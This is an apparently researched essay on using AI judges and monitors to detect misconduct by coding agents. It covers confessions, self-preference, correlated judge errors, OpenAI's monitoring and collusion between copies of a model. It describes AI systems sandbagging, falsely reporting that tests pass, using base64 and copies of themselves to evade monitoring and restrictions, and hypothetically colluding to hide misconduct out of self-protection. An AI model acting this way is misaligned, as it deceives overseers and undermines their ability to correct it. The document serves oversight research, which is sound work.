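OpenAI tested whether a model would confess to deliberately underperforming, using the same threat that a score above 50 percent would prevent deployment. Most of the apparent failures to confess that Barak and colleagues examined were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason for doing so. An investigator would learn from such a confession that the low score was unreliable, but not whether the model had been trying to influence its own deployment.

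The omission has at least three possible explanations: the model concealed its motive, could not identify it, or did not have it. If the model had read the rule as an instruction to do badly, a confession that mentions wrong answers but no plan to stay deployed would be accurate. The judge would still class it as incomplete, because its definition of the bad behaviour includes the motive. The o3 dispute is about this assumption that the motive was present.

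More confession training may not help much with judging motives, because the transcript usually contains much better evidence that an answer is wrong than of why the model gave it. A model could even learn to give a convincing motive because the judge expects one. A better way to check a confessed motive is to rerun the task with the reason for it removed. If a model says it underperformed to stay deployed, it should stop underperforming when its score doesn't affect deployment.

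### Why there is no reliable answer key

To measure how well any method detects deceptive motives, researchers need cases where they already know the motive. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such cases and give three reasons they are hard to obtain.

Misleading behaviour can be a learned response with no plan behind it. A dog may whine at the door because whining usually gets it into the garden, not because it wants its owner to believe it needs the toilet. If the dog carries on when the owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably following a habit. The billing agent could similarly have learned to end reports with "all tests pass" because such reports were rewarded. Rerunning the task with a user who already knows about the skipped test would help distinguish habit from an attempt to create a false belief.

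A model may also say something false because it is playing a role. Many tests ask a model to play a character with a reason to lie. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt that cast it as a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the president, the model described its posture and facial expression between lines of dialogue. It was apparently writing fiction and may not have been trying to deceive anybody. A judge that flags this transcript might be detecting deception by the character rather than by the model.

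The prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often label a statement as a lie because the model contradicts it in another context. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to abandon the claim in ordinary conversation. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie.

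Questioning the model doesn't solve this problem. Consistent answers to rephrased questions are normally good evidence of what a model believes, but a model keeping up a lie may be just as consistent. Asking in a new context removes the pressure to keep up the lie, but the model may hold different beliefs there.

Researchers can avoid having to establish the model's intent by looking for any statement it believes to be false. They still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether to count fiction.

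They can also label a case as deceptive when the model's reasoning states a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models when the plan is explicit. But labelling every other case as honest would mislabel any deception the model didn't put into words. A judge tested on those labels could get a high AUROC by searching the reasoning for words about deception, even though it would fail on a billing agent that never wrote down its plan.

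## Whether a model recognises and favours its own work

In Khullar and colleagues' study of code patches, moving the question to a new context removed most of the leniency. But a fresh instance of the billing agent still has the same weights as the one that produced the session. It might recognise the work as its own and judge it leniently, or approve it for the same reasons that led the agent to produce it.

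**Self-recognition** is the ability to tell one's own output from that of other models or people. **Self-preference** is the tendency to rate one's own output higher than its quality warrants. A model can have either without the other, since it may overrate its own report because it favours the style, without recognising the report as its own, or recognise its report and still give it a low rating. In this research, "own" means only that the same weights produced the text, so a fresh instance counts as the author of a session from another context.

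### Picking out one's own summaries

Most later work builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model each summarised news articles from two collections that included human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. In a separate prompt, they asked which was better. The prompts contained no record of the model writing its summary, so the judge was a fresh instance.

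GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All three models found it easiest to tell their summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 couldn't tell its own from those of the two GPT models at all. The two weaker models often chose by position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-3.5 switched to the other summary in 58 percent of cases and Llama 2 in 89 percent. To cancel this out, the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

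After fine-tuning on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified their own summaries with more than 90 percent accuracy, and this carried over from one collection of articles to the other. The summaries evidently contain plenty of clues to their author, but the models make little use of them without fine-tuning.

In the models that Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, as it would if models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers take this as evidence that the link isn't a side effect of training.

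Increased confidence could also explain this result. Both scores come from the model's confidence in its choices, and training for recognition made the models more confident. If a model already leaned slightly towards its own summaries, the added confidence alone could raise both scores. Panickssery and colleagues claim to have evidence for a causal link, but not to have proved one.

### Ten newer models that rarely name themselves

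More recent models did much worse in a different test. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, write stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. All ten then judged every text, one at a time. In one task they said whether they had written the text, and in the other they chose its author from a list of the ten models.

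With the list, the models named the right author 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves on the longer texts, and five on the shorter ones. Nearly all the answers (97.7 percent on the longer texts) named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 percent of the material. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with these families. GPT-5 once ruled out its own name on the grounds that GPT-5 "isn't released yet".

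A model that always answered "no" to the yes-or-no question would be right 90 percent of the time, because nine out of ten texts come from other models. Average accuracy was 82.1 percent on the shorter texts and 72.3 percent on the longer ones. Some models almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half, including many it hadn't written. Longer texts should contain more clues, so the drop in accuracy suggests the models were following a general habit of claiming or denying authorship.

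### Why the question format matters

A model can have some information about who wrote a text and still fail a test that asks it, yes or no, whether it wrote that text. Suppose it assigns a 3 percent chance of being the author to each of its own texts and a 1 percent chance to each text by anyone else. If researchers ask for a yes or no, it will always answer "no" and appear unable to recognise its own writing. But if they show it one text of each kind side by side and ask which is its own, it will choose correctly every time.

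Panickssery and colleagues also showed the models one summary at a time, asked whether they had written it, and measured the probability of a "yes". GPT-4 gave a very low probability to having written any of the summaries, including its own. Even so, it was the only one of the three models whose probabilities distinguished its own summaries from others' with any accuracy.

The list also makes the task harder because the model has to connect a style with a name. Developers collect most training data before a model is released, so the data may contain little about that model's own style. Another difference is that GPT-4 had to distinguish its summaries from those of people and two weaker models, while Bai and colleagues used ten capable models that may write more alike.

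Bai and colleagues didn't include a side-by-side comparison, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Their results are good evidence that models rarely report authorship correctly when they see only one text, which is the investigator's usual situation. So asking a fresh instance "Did you write this session?" is unlikely to reveal whether authorship is affecting its judgment, since a signal too weak to produce a "yes" could still change a score slightly.

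Newer models may also be better at recognising their own work. According to *Section 7*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had models invent the user's side of conversations and then try to tell the results from real transcripts. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests.) Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing. But the task was to tell a model's writing from a person's, which Panickssery and colleagues found to be the easiest kind of recognition. A model that does this well might still be unable to tell its own coding sessions from another model's.

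### When preferring one's own work is a mistake

A model that prefers its own work may be right that the work is better. Panickssery and colleagues had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so they couldn't separate bias from good judgment. They did have indirect evidence of bias. When two models compared their summaries with each other's, their average preferences for their own added up to more than 100 percent. This means that in some cases each model preferred its own summary, and they couldn't both be right.

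An invented example shows what a proper measurement requires. A judge compares its own patches for 100 bugs with a second model's patches, and exactly one of the two patches works for each bug. The judge prefers its own patch for 70 bugs, but tests show that its patch works for only 60. It chooses its own patch for 52 of those 60 bugs and for 18 of the 40 where its patch fails.

Only those 18 choices can be harmful, and some may be ordinary mistakes. To find out how many, the researchers take the same 40 bugs and replace the judge's own failing patch with a failing patch by a third model. If the judge now prefers the failing patch 16 times, it is mostly bad at spotting patches that don't work. Its self-preference is then 5 percentage points (18 out of 40 minus 16 out of 40), not the 45 percent it would have seemed without the third model.

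### Preferring one's own wrong answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from harmful preference. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. The judging models saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

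Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. When only one of two mathematics answers was correct and the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, preferred its own, it was right 96.6 percent of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred that answer 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent of the time on factual questions.

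These results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is the correct one in 950 of 1,000 pairs. It picks its own answer in 940 of those, and in 43 of the 50 pairs where its answer is wrong. When it picks its own answer, it is right almost 96 percent of the time, even though it makes that same choice in 86 percent of the pairs where its answer is wrong. A suspicious billing session is more likely to resemble one of the 50, so a judge with an excellent record on ordinary work can still be of little use to someone investigating it.

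### The same test with someone else's wrong answers

Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the judges would have preferred another model's wrong answers just as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added this control to four earlier experiments, including those by Chen and Panickssery. For each question where the judge's answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, they replaced it with a similarly inferior answer from another model. They then compared the probability that the judge gave to preferring its own answer with the probability it gave to preferring the replacement.

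Most of the apparent bias disappeared. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded what the judges showed towards other models' inferior answers. The results differ considerably between judges and tasks, however:

| Judge | Task | Preference for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
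| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries, XSUM | 50.0% | −19.8 |

The percentages for Qwen2.5-72B are lower than those Chen and colleagues report, partly because Roytburg's team averaged the probability of a vote, while Chen's team counted final verdicts.

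The last two rows concern the task from the original self-preference experiments. With the control in place, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred other models' inferior summaries more than their own. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on its judgment, but the bias that the earlier experiments seemed to show does not appear here. Recognition and preference may still be linearly related, but the preference is no longer clearly unfair.

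Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B seem to favour themselves on some tasks, and the remaining bias tends to be greater in larger models. This is a problem because people usually choose strong models as judges. Evidence on the strongest models is limited because they make few mistakes to study. The mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B is statistically clear but comes from only 20 questions.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict may not reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the effect was inconsistent, and the Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning.

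The control could also hide some bias. If a judge favours answers that resemble its own, and the substitute comes from a similar model, the judge will favour both answers and the subtraction will cancel part of the effect. Roytburg and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they chose substitutes in other ways, such as requiring the same wrong answer or a model of similar ability. But none of those methods makes the substitute unlike the judge's own writing.

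The bias that the control removes still matters to an investigator. Suppose the billing agent couldn't find the rounding bug and wrongly concluded that the refund test was faulty. A fresh instance probably can't find the bug either, and it may accept the same explanation. It would accept that explanation just as readily from another model, so this isn't self-preference, but the company still gets a wrong verdict. A similar problem may explain the overestimates by the fresh instances that Kaddour and colleagues tested on hard coding problems.

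### Recognition, familiarity and ability

In 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed an explanation of self-preference that doesn't require recognition. As *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* summarises it, judges favour text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

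perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.5, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely options. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so a model that favours predictable text when judging will tend to favour its own, even without any information about who wrote it.

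The explanations lead to different expectations about the billing session. If the fresh instance is lenient because it recognises the agent as itself, its leniency should depend on whom it takes the author to be, and could extend to another model's session that it mistakes for its own. If familiarity is responsible, a smooth and conventional "All tests pass" should benefit more than an unusual edit to a test file, so the judge may be more lenient about the false report than about the edit. If the judge is responding to real quality, it should credit the agent's good edits but mark down the false report, whoever wrote it. If it can't spot the fault, it should miss the same fault in anyone's session.

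An investigator could tell some of these apart by changing the transcript and checking whether the leniency changes:

| Source of the leniency | Attribute the session to another model | Reword the agent's messages | Use another model's session with the same concealed skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Less lenient | Less lenient | Less lenient |
| Familiarity | No change | Less lenient | Less lenient, unless the text is just as predictable |
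| Good work elsewhere in the session | No change | No change | No change if the other work is as good |
| Failure to spot the skip | No change | No change | No change |

Rewording is the riskiest of these changes because the exact words may be evidence. If one test was skipped, "all tests pass" and "the tests ran without failures" are different claims, and a careless paraphrase could replace one with the other.

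*Self- and Other-Labels*, published in August 2026, tried to remove differences in writing style. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 sentences from a fixed pool of 200 that described story events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told who had made them. The models wrote no new text, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, about five times the rate expected by chance.

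Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average rating than the others. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but almost every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was, the average self-preference among eight of the judges was 0.003 points, effectively zero. They had left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and including them raised the average to 0.18 points.

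A second analysis kept all ten judges and let the size of the effect differ between them. It found no significant self-preference on average, but the effect varied considerably between judges. This calls for caution because an investigator normally uses one judge, which may have a bias that disappears in an average over ten.

The study presents its result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. I don't think the result is enough to support that conclusion.

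The sentences came from a shared pool, and each judge received them in shuffled order, so a model's own selection may not have been much more predictable to it, word for word, than any other selection. Familiarity could matter more in a billing transcript, which is full of the agent's own phrasing.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

In a second experiment, the same researchers added labels. They paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had rated almost equally. They then presented each selection to the judge both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

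Judges rated selections 0.43 points higher on average when the selections were labelled as their own than when they were labelled as another model's. Actual authorship changed the average rating by 0.02 points, which could be chance. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, but not for the same reason. Compared with its ratings without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 rated selections higher when they were labelled as its own and hardly changed its ratings when they were labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 rated selections lower when they were labelled as the work of "another language model" and no higher when they were labelled as its own. Familiarity can't explain the effect of the labels, because the selections were identical under both.

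The researchers repeated the experiment on research proposals, after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It raised novelty scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores, so the label doesn't necessarily make a judge more lenient on every criterion.

Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries from two collections. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2.

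Anthropic has tested labels on transcripts much closer to the billing session. It often uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models, and wanted to know whether they would be more lenient towards Claude. A small Haiku-class model produced artificial agent sessions. In some, the agent misled the user or gave itself extra permissions. The judges rated how safely the agent behaved, and the prompt attributed each session either to Claude or to another company's leading model.

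Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured sessions with the Claude label, especially when the system prompt identified it as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured them in three of the test's four variants. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The system card also reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured Claude by less than 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

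These numbers are reassuring for the larger models, but they only measure the effect of the label. Anthropic deliberately used sessions that none of the judges had written, so the test can't show whether a judge recognises and favours its own work without a label. The label also named Claude in general, while an investigator might tell a fresh instance that it was the agent in the session.

A small average shift can also hide a few large errors. An average shift of 0.2 points could mean that one session in ten gets a score 2 points too high, and those could be the sessions with misconduct. Comparing miss rates under each label would show whether this is happening.

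Label effects are mostly small in these experiments, as they were for Khullar and colleagues. An investigator can avoid them by leaving authorship out of the prompt and removing the model's name from the transcript. Attributing every session to "another model" could produce more false alarms with a judge like GPT-5.5. If the investigator does use a label, it should be the same one they used when choosing the threshold for flagging a session.

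### From summaries and answers to misconduct

In most of these experiments, the model judged which of two pieces of work was better, or how good one was, whereas an investigator wants to know whether a particular report is true. The investigator's model can check the log to see whether the refund test ran, so a preference has less room to affect its verdict than when it judges originality or style. The results on summaries and stories may therefore overstate the risk for a question like "Did the agent disable any test?" They are more relevant to questions about how serious the edit was or whether the final message was misleading.

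Shared weights could also cause leniency that none of the self-preference experiments would detect. The agent skipped the test because its weights made that seem acceptable or worthwhile, and a fresh instance might apply the same standard. It would then excuse the skip in any model's session, so a comparison with other models' work would show no favouritism. But fresh instances don't always share the acting model's standard, and those of Kimi K2 Thinking never accepted opening the secret-number file as legitimate, though the acting model usually did.

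Neither Khullar and colleagues' experiment nor Anthropic's had a fresh instance read a session in which a model with the same weights deceived someone. Khullar and colleagues' code patches are closer to the billing session than news summaries are, but no false report accompanied them. Anthropic's sessions included deception, but by a model with different weights from the judge's.

A developer could fill this gap with the third-model control by collecting 20 sessions in which the agent concealed a skipped test and 20 in which another model did, matching the two sets for how easy the skip is to find, and removing the models' names. If a fresh instance of the agent flags 17 of the other model's sessions but only 9 of its own, it is probably favouring its own work, and the developer should use a different judge. If it flags 9 of each, it misses as many skips in the other model's work as in its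 own, and hiding the author's identity won't help.

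## Using a different model as the judge

If a fresh instance is more lenient toward its own model's sessions, the investigator can give the billing transcript to a model with different weights. That judge wrote none of the session, so self-preference can't affect its verdict. It should also show little self-attribution bias, which Khullar and colleagues usually found weak or absent when another model had written the patch.

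The larger benefit of using a different model could be that it has different blind spots. The agent's weights led it to skip the refund test, and the same weights may lead a fresh instance to overlook or accept the omission. Another company's model might not have that weakness. But companies train their models on overlapping data with similar methods, so the investigator can't assume that different models fail on different sessions. A different model may also be worse at following what the agent did.

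### What a second judge adds

Suppose the investigator gives every session to two judges and reviews any session that either judge flags. A bad session then goes undetected only if both judges miss it. If each judge misses 20 percent of bad sessions, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of them.

To allow for related misses, record each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. A judge that misses a share m of the bad sessions has an average of m and a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Now multiply the two judges' records for each session. The product is 1 only when both missed, so its average is the share of bad sessions that both miss. The correlation r between the misses is, by definition, the amount by which that share exceeds m₁m₂, divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

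both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two judges each miss 20 percent of bad sessions, the first misses 20 out of 100. When their misses are unrelated, the second judge catches 16 of those 20, and 4 escape both. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 8 percentage points (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08), so the second judge catches only 8 and 12 escape.

The same formula applies to false alarms. This table assumes that each judge also wrongly flags 20 percent of honest sessions, with the same correlation:

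| Correlation | Bad sessions that both miss | Honest sessions that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Independent judges catch more deception, but they also flag more honest sessions for the investigator to check. If the two judges' verdicts have a correlation of 1, the second judge's verdicts only repeat the first one's.

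Misses can be correlated even if the judges have nothing in common, because some sessions are hard for every judge, and a second judge helps least with those. Suppose half of the bad sessions contain an obvious skip that no judge misses, and the other half a well-hidden one that each judge misses 40 percent of the time. Each judge then misses 20 percent overall. Even if their misses on the hidden skips are unrelated, both judges miss 16 percent of those, or 8 percent of all bad sessions, which is a correlation of 0.25.

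### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the smaller one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On the larger one, with 349 models, the average was 42 percent, and random choice would give 13 percent.

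Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An investigator who picks a judge with a different name may therefore get one that behaves almost identically to the model being judged.

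*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

A vote wastes that knowledge because nobody can tell which model to believe. An investigator can often check a judge's report, since a judge that reports a disabled test can point to the line in the file. One such report is enough, even if every other judge found nothing wrong.

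Two more recent papers measure the correlation between judges directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. When k judges have an average correlation of r, their average verdict varies as much as that of

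k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

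Using a judge from a different company made little difference. The correlation between judges from the same family was only 0.05 higher than between judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.60.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a collection in which the better answer is known. The models picked the better answer 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

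Judges this accurate make few errors, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.68. But the correlation was similar, 0.60, on 300 pairs from a safety collection, where the three judges were right only 71 percent of the time. Part of the correlation comes from questions that are hard for all the strongest models. After the researchers adjusted for this, the average correlation between such models on RewardBench fell to 0.28.

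In the earlier example, where each judge misses 20 percent of bad sessions, a correlation of 0.56 would let 13 percent escape both judges. This is only a rough guide, because these experiments were about sentences and preferences, not misconduct in an agent's session. A developer can measure the relevant correlation by planting skipped tests in 100 sessions and recording which ones each judge misses. If each judge misses 20 sessions and 12 of those are missed by both, the correlation is 0.5.

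### Leniency towards similar models

Shared mistakes can also make a judge too generous to a model that resembles it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone. The measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

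similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. When two judges give yes-or-no verdicts and have equal error rates, this similarity equals r in the two-judge formula. The full version also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

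Goel and colleagues had nine judges, all open models from 2024, mark written answers by 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of this correlation arises because better models resemble capable judges more closely and also deserve higher marks. When they controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine.

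In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, compared with 67 percent of answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama scored 51 percent.

The judges may have scored similar models higher without favouring them. A judge without an answer key tends to accept the answers it would have given itself, including wrong ones, and a similar model gives more of these matching answers.

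The problem seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers. The high correlation between the three leading models of 2026 fits this pattern. Hossain and colleagues also found that on RewardBench, strong models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as strong models from the same company (0.40).

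A judge can also have a bias towards its own family, meaning other models from the same developer. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured this by comparing judges with people. Nine models answered 596 prompts and rated all the answers, while three trained annotators scored each answer on the same criteria. The researchers then fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is

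judge's score = judge's usual level + slope × human score + own-work bonus + family bonus

The usual level accounts for how strict or lenient a judge is, and the slope accounts for how closely it follows human opinion. The family bonus is the remaining amount by which a judge rates answers from other models in its own family above equally good answers from elsewhere. GPT and Claude judges gave this bonus, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, raised the scores of two older Claude models. The result held when the researchers replaced the human scores with ratings by models from other families.

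The effects were small, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Like self-preference, family bias should matter less for questions of fact than for ratings of seriousness. Choosing a judge from another company is a sensible precaution against family bias, but the correlations between different companies' models suggest that it won't remove most shared mistakes.

### When the judge is weaker than the agent

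Errors are less correlated between strong and weak models. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and five small open ones, but the small models were right just 66 percent of the time. The following estimates put these error rates and correlations into the two-judge formula, treating a judge's overall error rate as both its miss rate and its false alarm rate:

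| Judges | Bad sessions that escape | Honest sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One strong judge | 8% | 8% |
| Two strong judges | 5% | 11% |
| One strong and one weak judge | 4% | 38% |

Adding the weak judge reduces misses slightly more than adding a second strong one would, because its errors are almost unrelated to the strong judge's. However, it more than triples false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to check a flag. Opening a file to look for a skip marker takes a minute, but investigating a vague suspicion about motive could take days.

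A majority vote doesn't make good use of this independence either. Adding the five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's vote was right on 91.5 percent of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the safety pairs, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3 percent.

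A weak judge may also be unable to recognise good work. Kim and colleagues had one model judge others by using its own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

In an invented example with 100 questions, the judge answers 70 correctly and a stronger model answers 85 correctly, including 65 that the judge also gets right. The judge marks the stronger model's other 20 correct answers wrong because its own answers differ. Both models are wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of these they give the same wrong answer, which the judge accepts. The stronger model therefore scores 71 instead of 85.

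In the billing agent's case, a weaker judge could report a legitimate but unfamiliar repair as suspicious, or accept a false technical explanation that it can't check. Being weaker matters less when the judge is asked what happened, because finding a disabled test in the log takes much less ability than repairing the rounding bug. The judges in Kim and colleagues' study had no log, so they had to rely on what they knew.

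Developers may still prefer a weaker judge because they have more reason to trust it. A **trusted monitor** is a judge model that they consider too weak or too well understood to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. An untrusted monitor is as capable as the acting model and often a copy of it. Research has generally found that the models developers can most easily trust are worse at detecting subtle misconduct.

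A company's small models may not be independent judges of its larger ones, however. Developers often make small models by distillation, which trains them to imitate a larger model, and they could learn its faults along with its abilities.

### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

OpenAI mostly relies on the monitor's capability. In March 2026, it described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The main monitor was then GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model. The monitor read the full session, including everything the agent had seen, its tool calls and its raw chain of thought.

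The system covered 99.9 percent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. Most of the remainder came from custom or local setups, which the company was working to include. The system sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes.

The monitor found agents that encoded commands in base64 to get past monitoring. Base64 turns readable text into a string of letters and digits. Some agents called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its models were too eager to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal. It found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging in real use, and no sign of motives beyond the task.

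One case shows how hard it is to judge motives, even with access to an agent's full reasoning. After receiving hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, an agent began writing instructions meant to manipulate the sender, including a command to delete security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. Some readers thought the agent was trying to make the messages stop.

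When the agent also runs on GPT-5.4, this monitor is a fresh instance of the same model rather than a different model. A model that schemed might decline to report itself. The OpenAI researcher who presented the work acknowledged this concern but still thought the strongest models were the best monitors for now, partly because most of the misconduct found so far came from a fixation on completing the task or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also runs several monitors on each session, including older models. The older models' errors may be less correlated with the newest model's, but OpenAI's account includes no figures on this.

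The monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, as well as cases they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a low miss rate, because employees and the monitor may notice the same obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 bad sessions, of which employees report the 20 most obvious and the monitor flags 50, including those 20. The monitor has then caught every case employees reported but missed half of the total. To find out how many subtle cases the monitor misses, OpenAI would need to test it on sessions with planted misconduct that employees are unlikely to notice.

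## Collusion between instances

OpenAI's main monitor is sometimes a second copy of the agent it checks, and that copy might conceal the agent's misconduct. **Collusion** means that a judge recognises misconduct but reports it as acceptable. For example, a fresh instance of the billing agent would be colluding if it recognised that the agent had disabled the refund test and lied about it, but told the company that the session was fine.

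Developers accept the risk of collusion because a trusted monitor can miss what a more capable agent does. An untrusted monitor, a judge as capable as the acting model, closes that gap in ability. But Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Organisms of Collusion* that a model monitored by a copy of itself may cover up its own misbehaviour.

### How copies could cover for one another without communicating

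Two copies of a model may not need to communicate to collude, because they share whatever dispositions training gave them. Suppose the billing agent has a tendency to protect AI systems from being replaced. It hides the skipped test because the failure might count against it. A fresh instance that reads the session has the same tendency, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. Rivera and colleagues also assume that the instances exchange no messages. The agent could even predict the judge's silence by working out what it would do in the judge's place.

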